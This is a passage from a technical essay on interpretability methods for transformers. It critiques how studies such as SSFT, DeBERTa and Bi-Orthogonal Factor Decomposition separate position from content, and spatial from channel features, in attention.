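The simplest improvement on canonical correlation is a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, such as distance correlation. It computes the distance between every pair of samples within each stream, centres the two tables of distances, and correlates them. In the population, it is zero only if the streams are independent. In the example where one stream stores $(c, l)$ and the other stores $cl$, the canonical correlation is zero and the distance correlation is 0.53. Like any such measure, it needs a baseline from shuffled pairs, because finite samples give positive values even for independent streams.

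Neural networks can also estimate mutual information directly, by learning to tell true pairs of spatial and channel vectors from mismatched ones. These estimates depend on the size of the network and the number of samples, and a weak estimator gives a low value even when the streams share a lot of information. Comparisons between papers that used different estimators are therefore unreliable.

Cross-decoding is easier to interpret. The steps are:

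1. Freeze the trained model and collect both streams' features for a large set of images.
2. Train a linear model to predict the whole channel stream from the spatial stream, and a small nonlinear network to do the same.
3. Measure the share of variance each predicts on images from a different scene or a separate part of the same one.
4. Repeat in the other direction, and again with an untrained model.

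Unlike the first canonical correlation, the score weights each direction by its variance, so a shared feature with little variance can't dominate it. Running the prediction both ways matters because it can succeed one way and fail the other. For example, the pair $(c, l)$ predicts $cl$ perfectly, but $cl$ alone gives no information about the colour. If the nonlinear network does much better than the linear one, canonical correlation has missed a good part of the overlap.

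A second kind of decoding tests for named factors. One classifier is trained to predict the material from the spatial stream, and another to predict the location of a field boundary from the channel stream. If the streams separate the two factors, both classifiers should fail, while the same classifiers trained on the other stream should succeed. This tests the claim more directly than any overall measure of dependence, because two streams can be nearly independent even if each mixes both factors. In the rotated Gaussian example from the first section, the two new coordinates are independent, but each mixes both originals.

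### Changing one stream and watching the output

Decoding shows what a stream contains, which may differ from what the network takes from it. Musiat, Ebert and Wasenmüller (2026), in *SSFT*, tested the second by switching off one branch at a time. Their spectral branch uses the recorded bands as tokens and applies attention among them at each location separately. The spatial branch is a small convolutional network. The two meet in a cross-attention step, where the spatial features supply the queries and the spectral features supply the keys and values. To disable a branch, they set its features to zero just before this step:

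| Branches in use | Satellite scenes | Fruit condition | Debris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.56 | 61.72 | 93.33 | 84.87 |
| Spatial only | 90.24 | 56.07 | 66.46 | 70.92 |
| Spectral only | 21.30 | 43.87 | 49.67 | 38.28 |

Musiat and colleagues conclude that both branches contribute and that spatial modelling is essential. The first conclusion is well supported. Performance on debris drops sharply without the spectral branch, which makes sense because the materials in that task look alike and differ mainly in their spectra.

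The spectral-only accuracy of 21.30 per cent underestimates what the spectra contain. In the paper's own comparison, a one-dimensional convolutional network, which processes a spectrum along its wavelengths, scored 91.04 on the same scenes. Deleting the spatial features also removes the network's ability to weight some spectral features more than others. With the spatial features set to zero, the queries are zero, so all the attention scores are equal and every location receives the same plain average of the spectral values. Deleting the spectral features doesn't disrupt fusion in this way, because the values become zero, cross-attention adds nothing, and the residual connection passes the spatial features through intact.

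The spatial branch also contains spectral information, because its first layer computes weighted sums of all the bands at each pixel. This helps explain how the branch classifies 90 per cent of the satellite pixels on its own. The experiment shows that the network uses both branches, but not whether they contain different information.

Marikkar and colleagues shifted each band of the JUMP-CP images by two pixels in a random direction. DC-ViT's accuracy fell from 73.26 to 29.95 per cent, while a model with joint attention over all tokens fell only from 67.51 to 57.52. Such a small shift should barely affect spatial attention within a band, so the drop probably comes from band attention, which relies on the same position showing the same thing in every band. The path described as handling relations between bands thus depends heavily on spatial alignment. Further training on shifted images brought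 DC-ViT's accuracy back up to 68.08 per cent.

Swapping streams between scenes is the best intervention for testing whether the channel stream encodes what is in a scene and the spatial stream encodes where it is. The test can use synthetic scenes with a field of corn or soybeans on the left or the right. One readout is trained to identify the crop and another to identify the side, both from the fused features of normal scenes. The spatial stream from "corn, left" is then combined with the channel stream from "soybeans, right". If the streams are separated as claimed, the readouts should output soybeans and left. An output of corn would mean that the crop readout relies on the spatial stream. Unlike features set to zero, the swapped features are ones the network produces in normal use, although the combination may still be unusual.

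The residual connection in DisentangleFormer complicates this because it adds the original crop and side back to the fused result. The swap should therefore be done within one block, with the readouts applied to the fused features before that addition. It should also be repeated for every block. A clean result in the first would not carry over to the second, because both paths in the second start from the first block's mixed output.

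## Separating position from content inside attention scores

A head might put a weight of 0.88 on a patch because the patch resembles the query, because it lies directly above the query, or for both reasons. The attention map looks the same in every case. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at the scores that softmax turns into weights and work out which parts of the two tokens produced each score.

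### Four terms in one score

The first section split a token's vector into an overall average, a positional part and a content part. If we ignore the average for now, token $i$ is $p_i + c_i$. With $M = W_qW_k^\top$ as before, the score of key $j$ for query $i$, before scaling, is

$$(p_i + c_i)\,M\,(p_j + c_j)^\top = p_iMp_j^\top + p_iMc_j^\top + c_iMp_j^\top + c_iMc_j^\top$$

The first term depends only on the two patches' positions, and the last only on their contents. The second and third terms each pair one patch's position with the other's content. If the second term dominates, patches along the bottom edge might attend to faces wherever they appear. If the third dominates, grass patches might attend to the top row whatever it contains.

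Suppose a query has positional part (1, 0) and content part (0, 1). One key has positional part (2, 0) and content part (0, 2), and a second key is all zeros. Two heads have the matrices

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Heads A and B both give the first key a score of 2 and the second a score of 0, so both attention maps are (0.88, 0.12). Head A's score comes entirely from matching positions, while head B's comes entirely from matching content. If the two keys exchange contents, head A still gives 0.88 to the first key, but head B now gives it to the second. A third head with the matrix $(M_A + M_B)/2$ gives the first key 1 for position and 1 for content, so it also starts with a weight of 0.88 on that key. After the exchange, each key scores 1 and the head weights them equally.

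The position and content terms add up in the attention score, but their effects on the attention weight are not additive. In the third head, removing either term lowers the weight from 0.88 to 0.73, and removing the other as well lowers it to 0.50. The first removal lowers the weight by 0.15 and the second by 0.23, regardless of which term is removed first, so no fixed share of the 0.88 can be attributed to position.

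Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, proposed drawing each term as a separate map. They tried this on heads that help the language model GPT-2 continue repeated text. The position–position term accounted for the pattern in heads that attend to neighbouring words, and the content–content term accounted for it in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current word or to the word after that copy. Separate maps can distinguish heads that look alike in an ordinary map. For example, if a text repeats at a fixed interval, a head that attends to the earlier copy of a word and a head that always attends that far back produce the same diagonal line.

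The expansion assumes that the network adds position to the tokens. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The matrix between the two tokens then changes with their distance, so even the content–content term can depend on position. Song and Zhong measured the relative size of the positional part of the tokens as 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. Attention in Llama 2 can still depend heavily on position, because the rotation affects the scores without passing through the token vectors.

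### Models that compute the terms separately

Some architectures separate content from position by design. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a language model that gives each word a content vector and keeps a separate set of vectors for relative positions, one for each distance up to a limit of 512. Each kind of vector has its own query and key matrices. The attention score is the sum of three terms: content-to-content, content-to-position and position-to-content. He, Liu and colleagues left out a position-to-position term because they expected it to add little when positions are relative.

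DeBERTa can still attend by distance alone, even though it omits the position-to-position term. That term would add the same amount to the score of every pair of words at a given distance. The content-to-position term can do this too if all content vectors share a component, because that component's contribution to the score depends on the distance and not on the word.

He and colleagues trained versions of a smaller DeBERTa without some of its parts. The scores are accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, F1 on the question-answering set SQuAD v2.0, and accuracy on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams:

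| Version | MNLI | SQuAD v2.0 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.3 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| No content-to-position | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| No position-to-content | 86.0 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| No late absolute positions | 86.1 | 81.3 | 70.3 |

The mixed terms seem to help, most clearly on RACE. The MNLI differences are small, given that five fine-tuning runs of a base-size DeBERTa ranged from 86.1 to 86.5. No version includes the position-to-position term, so the table cannot show whether dropping it lowered the scores.

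He and colleagues call this "disentangled attention", which is accurate as a description of the architecture, but only for the scores. The layer uses the scores to mix content vectors, so from the second layer onwards those vectors also carry information about word order. For example, if a head attends to the previous word, each word's content vector afterwards contains information about the word before it, and putting the same words in a different order changes the vectors.

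The paper also shows attention maps from the last layer. RoBERTa, a similar model without the split, has a bright diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, and vertical stripes at common words and punctuation. DeBERTa's diagonal is faint, and its only stripe is at the [CLS] token. He and colleagues attribute the faint diagonal to a separate component that adds absolute positions just before the model predicts missing words, because the diagonal is more visible without it. They conjecture that a stripe at [CLS] is desirable, since later tasks often use that token as a summary. But a stripe can also mark a sink that contributes almost nothing, as discussed in the section on registers. The figures show only the total weights for a few sentences, so they are not evidence that the model separates position from content. Plotting the three terms separately would have been easy, since the model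 already computes them.

ALiBi makes nearly the opposite choice from DeBERTa. It adds no position to the tokens and instead subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between query and key, so its only positional term is a position–position one. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the vision transformer DINOv2 to use a two-dimensional version. They switched off its original position embeddings and trained it to reproduce its old output features with the four most positional channels set to zero. The new features contained less position information, yet simple classifiers fitted to them largely kept their accuracy at labelling regions of photographs. Useful content features can evidently exist with much less position in them, but the fine-tuning changed the network, so the result doesn't show that the original DINOv2 kept position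 and content separate.

### Paired query and key directions

The four terms show what kind of information produced a score but not which features matched. A head of ViT-Base works with 64-number queries and keys, but their axes are arbitrary, as the section on published figures explained. The singular value decomposition avoids this problem by working on $M$ itself:

$$M = \sum_n \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top, \qquad x_i M x_j^\top = \sum_n (x_i \cdot u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

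Each $u_n$ is a direction in the query token, and $v_n$ is the matching direction in the key token. Together they form a mode, whose strength is $\sigma_n$. The $u_n$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_n$, so a query that lies exactly along $u_1$ interacts only with keys that have a component along $v_1$. A head of ViT-Base has at most 64 modes.

For example, let fur be (1, 0) and eyes be (0, 1), and let

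$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest mode has $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_1 = (0, 1)$ and $\sigma_1 = 3$, so fur attends to eyes. The cosine between $u_1$ and $v_1$ is 0, because the query and key features differ. If $M$ had 3 and 1 on its diagonal instead, fur would attend to fur and the cosine would be 1.

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) computed these cosines for 16 vision transformers, averaging over each head's modes with more weight on the stronger ones. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth. They describe early attention as grouping similar patches and late attention as gathering context from different ones. In some models, including several trained without labels, the average rose again in the last few layers. One such model, SimMIM, lost this rise after fine-tuning on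 classification, which suggests that the training task matters.

Individual modes were often easy to interpret. In one, an animal's face attended to its eyes, nose and mouth. In another, a fish or other object in someone's hand attended to the person. Some early modes represented position. Pan and colleagues illustrated each mode with the ImageNet images that gave it the largest scores, so the examples show each mode at its clearest rather than as it typically behaves.

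A cosine near zero in a late layer doesn't by itself show that the head has learned to gather context. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a head with random weights would also average near zero. The high cosines in early layers, however, must come from training.

Pan and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment with actual attention maps. They used 2,001 images, each containing a group of similar objects and one that stands out. They took one patch on the odd object and one on a similar object as queries, then added up the attention weight on the same kind of object, on the other kind, and on the background. In most models, the same kind of object received the most weight in early layers, and the other regions gained weight in deeper layers. This supports their interpretation, but two other effects could also shift weight towards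 the background. Attention may become more even with depth, which would bring each region's weight closer to its share of the image area, and attention sinks may form on plain background.

None of this separates position from content, because a cosine of 1 could mean either that sky patches attend to sky patches or that the top row attends to the top row. Pan and colleagues classified modes as positional by inspecting them, but a single ViT-Base has more than 9,000 modes, which is too many to inspect.

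### From tokens to nine energies

Bi-orthogonal Factor Decomposition (BFD) puts the two methods together. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* takes its split of the tokens from Song and Zhong and its modes from work such as Pan and colleagues'. The procedure for one layer is as follows:

1. Run the network on many images and split every token vector into the layer mean (the overall average), the positional part and the content part, as in the first section.
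2. Decompose each head's $M$ into modes.
3. Project the three parts of every token onto each mode's query direction and key direction.
4. For each combination of a query part and a key part, multiply the two projections by $\sigma_n$, square the product, and sum over tokens. This is the energy of that combination.

The example from the first section had a layer mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a top-left token with positional part (−0.3, 0.4) and content part (0.1, −0.1). Use that token as the query, and let the mode's query direction be (1, 0), so the projections are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. Let the key's projections be 0.5 for the mean, −0.1 for position and 0.4 for content, and let $\sigma$ be 2. The nine products are:

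| Part of the query | Key: layer mean | Key: position | Key: content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer mean | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Position | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Content | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The nine terms sum to 0.48, the mode's contribution to the score. Their energies are their squares, such as 0.0064 for content–content, 0.0036 for position–position and 0.0576 for a position query with a content key. BFD then averages the two directions of each mixed pair, which reduces the nine energies to six. This averaging removes the distinction between a head where faces attend to the bottom edge and one where the bottom edge attends to faces.

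The entries in the first column are the same for every key, because every key contains the same layer mean. Softmax therefore cancels them, as it cancelled the shift of the keys in *AttentionViz*. In this example, the first column has 60 per cent of the energy but no effect on the attention weights. The layer–position energy averages one entry that affects the weights (−0.10) with one that doesn't (−0.30). Dropping the first column before squaring would fix this.

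The top-right entry raises the score of a key with certain content by the same amount for every query, which is one way a vertical stripe can arise in an attention map.

One of the paper's reconstruction formulas, as printed, pairs each part only with itself. The sum is exact only if it also includes pairs of different parts, as the table does.

### What the energies show

The paper uses 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set to compare ViT-B/16, which was trained on labels and has 196 patch tokens, and DINOv2-B/14 with registers, which was trained without labels and has 256 patch tokens. Both networks have 12 layers of 12 heads. In both, content–content and content–position together account for most of the energy, particularly in deeper layers. DINOv2 has more content–position energy than ViT at every layer and spreads its energy over more modes.

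Content would dominate even if the heads had no preference for it, yet the paper takes this dominance as confirmation that attention performs semantic computation. For a matrix $M$ with random independent entries, the expected energy of a pair is proportional to the squared length of the query part times that of the key part. If the content parts of the tokens have four times the squared length of the positional parts, the relative energies are 16 for content–content, 4 for each mixed direction and 1 for position–position. Content–content would then have 64 per cent of the energy in an untrained head, the mixed pairs 32 per cent and position–position 4 per cent. The paper reports no such baseline. Repeating the calculation with random directions $u_n$ and $v_n$ and the original strengths would provide one, and a head would count as content-selective only if its content–content share exceeded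 that baseline.

To study specialisation, the paper places each mode in a triangle whose corners represent the layer mean, position and content. Modes cluster near the corners in both networks, slightly more tightly in DINOv2. The main text concludes that heads also specialise, and that analysing a network one head at a time is therefore not fundamentally incomplete.

Two details weaken that conclusion. First, the appendix describes specialisation at the level of single modes "rather than at the level of whole heads", since one head contains modes of different kinds. Second, the paper's formulas normalise the energies so that each type of interaction sums to one over a head's modes, which allows comparison between modes but not between types. Suppose a head has 100 units of content energy and 1 unit of position energy, and one of its modes has 5 units of the content energy and 0.5 of the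 position energy. That mode has ten times as much content energy as position energy, but its normalised shares are 0.05 for content and 0.5 for position, which would put it near the position corner. If the triangles use these shares, as the appendix implies, modes could look specialised for position when their scores come mostly from content. The comparison between layers must use a different normalisation, because this one would give every type the same total.

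The paper plots the positional parts alone along their three main directions of variation. In DINOv2, they form a slightly bent sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other as in the image grid. In the supervised network, the grid collapses towards a line by layer 5.

A network can retain the second dimension even when the plot collapses to a line. If it stored a patch's column $x$ and row $y$ as $(10x, 0.1y)$, the plot would look like a line, but both could be read off exactly. The paper's own classifiers show that both networks retain position information. They identify a patch's exact position almost perfectly in early layers and about 20 per cent of the time in the deepest, where guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls sooner in the supervised network, which agrees with the plots.

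Results from Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the contrast extends beyond these two networks. They found strong positional signals in the output of several models trained without labels, including DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches. The signals were much weaker in DeiT, CLIP and EVA02. The absence of labels may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their training data and other details. The researchers used microscope images of uniform materials, which have no typical top or bottom. With ImageNet, if sky is usually at the top of a photograph, the average vector there contains something typical of sky, and BFD counts it as position.

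### A validation that could hardly fail

A linear classifier trained to identify each token's position from the content part did no better than chance at any layer. The test used all 5,000 images, or 1.28 million tokens for DINOv2. The paper therefore concludes that the split separates position from content without leakage.

The classifier had almost no opportunity to succeed. The split subtracts each position's average, so the content vectors at every position average to zero. Consider the classifier with all its weights at zero, which gives each of $K$ positions the same probability. The direction in which training would change the weights for position $k$ depends on

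$$\sum_{n}\Big(\frac{1}{K} - y_{nk}\Big)c_n$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if token $n$ is at position $k$ and 0 otherwise. The sum of all content vectors is zero, and so is the sum over position $k$, so the whole expression vanishes. The training objective has no other, better minimum, which means that guessing is the best that this classifier can do on the images used to compute the averages. The result confirms that the subtraction was done correctly, and would be the same for any network.

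Position can survive the subtraction in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Let a patch's colour be $c = 1$ for red and −1 for blue, and its side of the image be $s = 1$ for left and −1 for right. Suppose both colours are equally common on each side, and the network stores the pair $(c, cs)$. Both numbers average to zero on the left and on the right, so BFD assigns the whole vector to content, and a linear classifier can't identify the side. But their product, $c \times cs = s$, gives the side.

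This matters for the finding that content dominates. If a head compares the second number of two tokens, the score is $c_1s_1c_2s_2$, which changes when either patch moves to the other side. BFD would count this score as a pure content–content interaction. Song and Zhong acknowledge a related limit in their method. Its remainder collects interactions the averages cannot capture, and they found that this remainder was not negligible but left its structure to future work.

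A better test would compute the averages on one set of images, then train a small nonlinear classifier to predict position from the content parts of another set. If the classifier also failed, the claim of no leakage would be much stronger. Otherwise, its accuracy would indicate how much position information the content parts still contain.

### Orthogonal in which sense?

The paper describes the positional and content parts as orthogonal. In BFD this means that their dot product averages to zero over images, which follows from subtracting the averages. This is true for a trained network, a random one, or a table of random numbers, and it doesn't imply that the two parts are independent. In the example above, the average dot product is zero even though the content vector determines the side.

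Song and Zhong measured whether the positional vectors are nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent a text's overall content, which is a stronger property that a network could lack. The typical cosine between them was 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and BERT, below the value of about 0.1 that they give for random vectors. If $M$ also keeps these directions apart, the mixed terms disappear and a head can match position and content independently. The evidence for near-orthogonality is much weaker in BLOOM, where the cosine was about 0.15, and in Llama 2, where it ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. Even the low cosines describe only directions, so position and content could still depend on each other, as in the colour example.

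### Energy is not an effect on the output

Energy describes the scores before softmax, so it is only an indirect measure of what the network does. Because energy squares each term, two large terms that cancel each other still have large energies. The effect of softmax also depends on how far apart the scores already are. With a single rival key at zero, raising a key's score from 0 to 1 increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases its weight only from 0.993 to 0.998. The head then multiplies the weights by value vectors, which neither Pan and colleagues nor BFD examines. A head with high position–position energy would contribute almost nothing if it attended to a sink token whose value vector is near zero.

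An experimenter could measure the effect of each term directly by removing it and running the rest of the network. To remove the position–position term, for example, the experimenter could replace it in each head with its average over keys, reapply softmax, and record the change in the head's output and the model's accuracy. The ConViT experiment in the section on published figures did something similar when it forced heads to use only content or only position.

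BFD still adds a good deal to an attention map, because it covers every head and thousands of images and measures how much each head attends by position. It also yields a prediction that researchers can test without relying on averages or linear classifiers. If an early-layer head has mostly position–position energy, its map should stay in place when researchers shuffle the patches, while a content–content head's map should move with them. Agreement between the energies and the shuffling test for all 144 heads would be strong evidence that the classification is right.

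### Position and content are not rows and columns

Even a perfect split of attention scores into position and content would not settle whether transformers separate spatial and channel features, because both parts have an entry in every channel, as the first section showed.

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested how well each output channel of DINOv2 predicts a patch's location. They found a few channels whose values rise steadily across the image, along a diagonal or outwards from the centre, almost regardless of what the image shows. In a channel attention map, two such channels could score highly with each other simply because both increase towards the same corner, so a bright cell would reflect spatial layout.

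How position spreads over channels also varies with the architecture. DINOv2 adds position embeddings at the input, so position starts out spread over many channels. The signal then weakens in later layers. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, and its channels become more positional with depth. A researcher could therefore find position concentrated in a few channels of one model and spread over many in another, although both have the same rows and columns.

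A few channels devoted to position would be a form of separation within feature space worth measuring. But that separation would apply to a patch's place in the grid, whereas an object's location counts as content, as the first section noted. A head with 100 per cent content–content energy could therefore match tokens by what the object is, where it is, or a feature that mixes the two.
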